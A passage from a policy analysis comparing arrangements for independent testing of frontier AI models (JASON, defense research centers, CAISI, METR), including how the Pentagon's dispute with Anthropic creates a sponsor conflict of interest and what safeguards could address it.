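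JASON is the most independent of its sponsor because its members have other jobs, and they have given up money to protect their membership rules. Five-year agreements would give the laboratory and the rapid response team some security. The defense centers also have them, but their sponsor has a direct interest in the results. CAISI's mark is low because of the reported White House role. Private evaluators would not rely on one agency for their income but would need its accreditation. A developer's own testers work for the company whose model they judge.

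The laboratory would start with no staff and therefore no expertise of its own, and few of JASON's professors have worked with the largest models. The defense centers have published useful tests, such as MITRE's hacking tests, but have shown less ability to assess a closed frontier model. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations on a very small budget. METR, a private evaluator, found real weaknesses in Anthropic's case for the safety of its models, but there are few organizations like it.

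Outsiders need a developer's consent to test its unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with five developers, who could extend them to a Commerce laboratory or response team. Under the executive order, a defense center could have access to a model for up to 30 days if both the developer and the government let it take part. Anthropic has given METR closer access than any of these arrangements provide, but can withdraw it. JASON has no standing access to models and no large computers.

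Existing centers could start within months, as the computer emergency team did, and JASON could report after one summer. CAISI is already testing models but would need more than 18 months to reach its full new capacity. The clearinghouse would have to accredit evaluators before assigning any work.

Almost all of these arrangements are weak on publication. The defense centers' reports would be classified, CAISI has published little lately, and JASON's sponsors own its reports. The Federation wants the laboratory's researchers to be free to publish, but Commerce would have to agree. The response team would circulate warnings and keep some of its work secret. METR can publish its broad conclusions, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for one report. Developers publish long safety reports but choose what to leave out.

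The rapid response team is the only design without a low mark, partly because the committee left much of it undecided. Adding up the marks would also be misleading, because a center without access to the models gains little from its other strengths.

### When the sponsor is a party

The Pentagon buys AI models, and it is in court with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the defense centers would assess. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use commercial models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that attack without human intervention. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government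 usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for it in the summer. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Seventeen former national security officials then filed a brief calling the Pentagon's security reasons a pretext for retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

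If Lincoln Laboratory assessed a new version of Claude now, it would have to send its full report to a department that has called Anthropic a security risk and might use any weakness against the company. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to take part. The designation also effectively bars defense contractors from doing commercial business with Anthropic, so lawyers would first have to decide whether it allowed MIT or MITRE to sign a testing agreement. Other developers might worry too, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills.

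Liu replies that the centers would only test models and that their records would come from outside the office making the decision. This is a safeguard against careless or arbitrary decisions by the NSA. The centers' staff are not the Pentagon's lawyers, and JASON and RAND have both told the Pentagon things it did not want to hear. As a buyer, the Pentagon also has good reason to want honest reports of a model's flaws.

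The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs cover only the interests of the center and its people, so they do not require a sponsor to step aside when it is in a dispute with the company under review. Even an accurate report on Claude from such a sponsor's center would be open to suspicion, and suspicion alone was enough to make Project RAND a burden to Douglas Aircraft. This objection is much weaker when a defense center develops general testing methods or examines models that anyone can download.

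Moving the center to Commerce would avoid the lawsuit, but Commerce promotes AI exports. No large department is likely to be completely neutral about AI, so the choice of sponsor matters less than whether another agency can take over as sponsor.

Having several sponsors, each with its own contract, would help an AI center. *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the NNSA's rescue of JASON in 2019, which shows the value of a second sponsor. The center's agreement could also require a sponsor that is suing or negotiating with a company to let another sponsor supervise any assessment of that company. The Energy Department, for example, could then supervise the work on Claude. These arrangements would protect the center from a quarrel with one department, but not from the White House, to which all the departments answer.

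Reporting to Congress would give the center some protection from the White House. The center could send each assessment to the relevant committees on the day the sponsor received it, with secret findings going to members who are allowed to see them. Congress has already used its power similarly by ordering the plutonium study. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a proposed law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require independent audits of frontier systems. But committees can be partisan too, and a developer might share less if more people would see the results.

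A testing agreement could also give the developer the right to see the technical findings, respond to them, and ask a center with a different sponsor to repeat the tests. The FFRDC rules do not provide these rights. At about one staff-year per assessment, repeating the tests on a few disputed models each year would not cost much.
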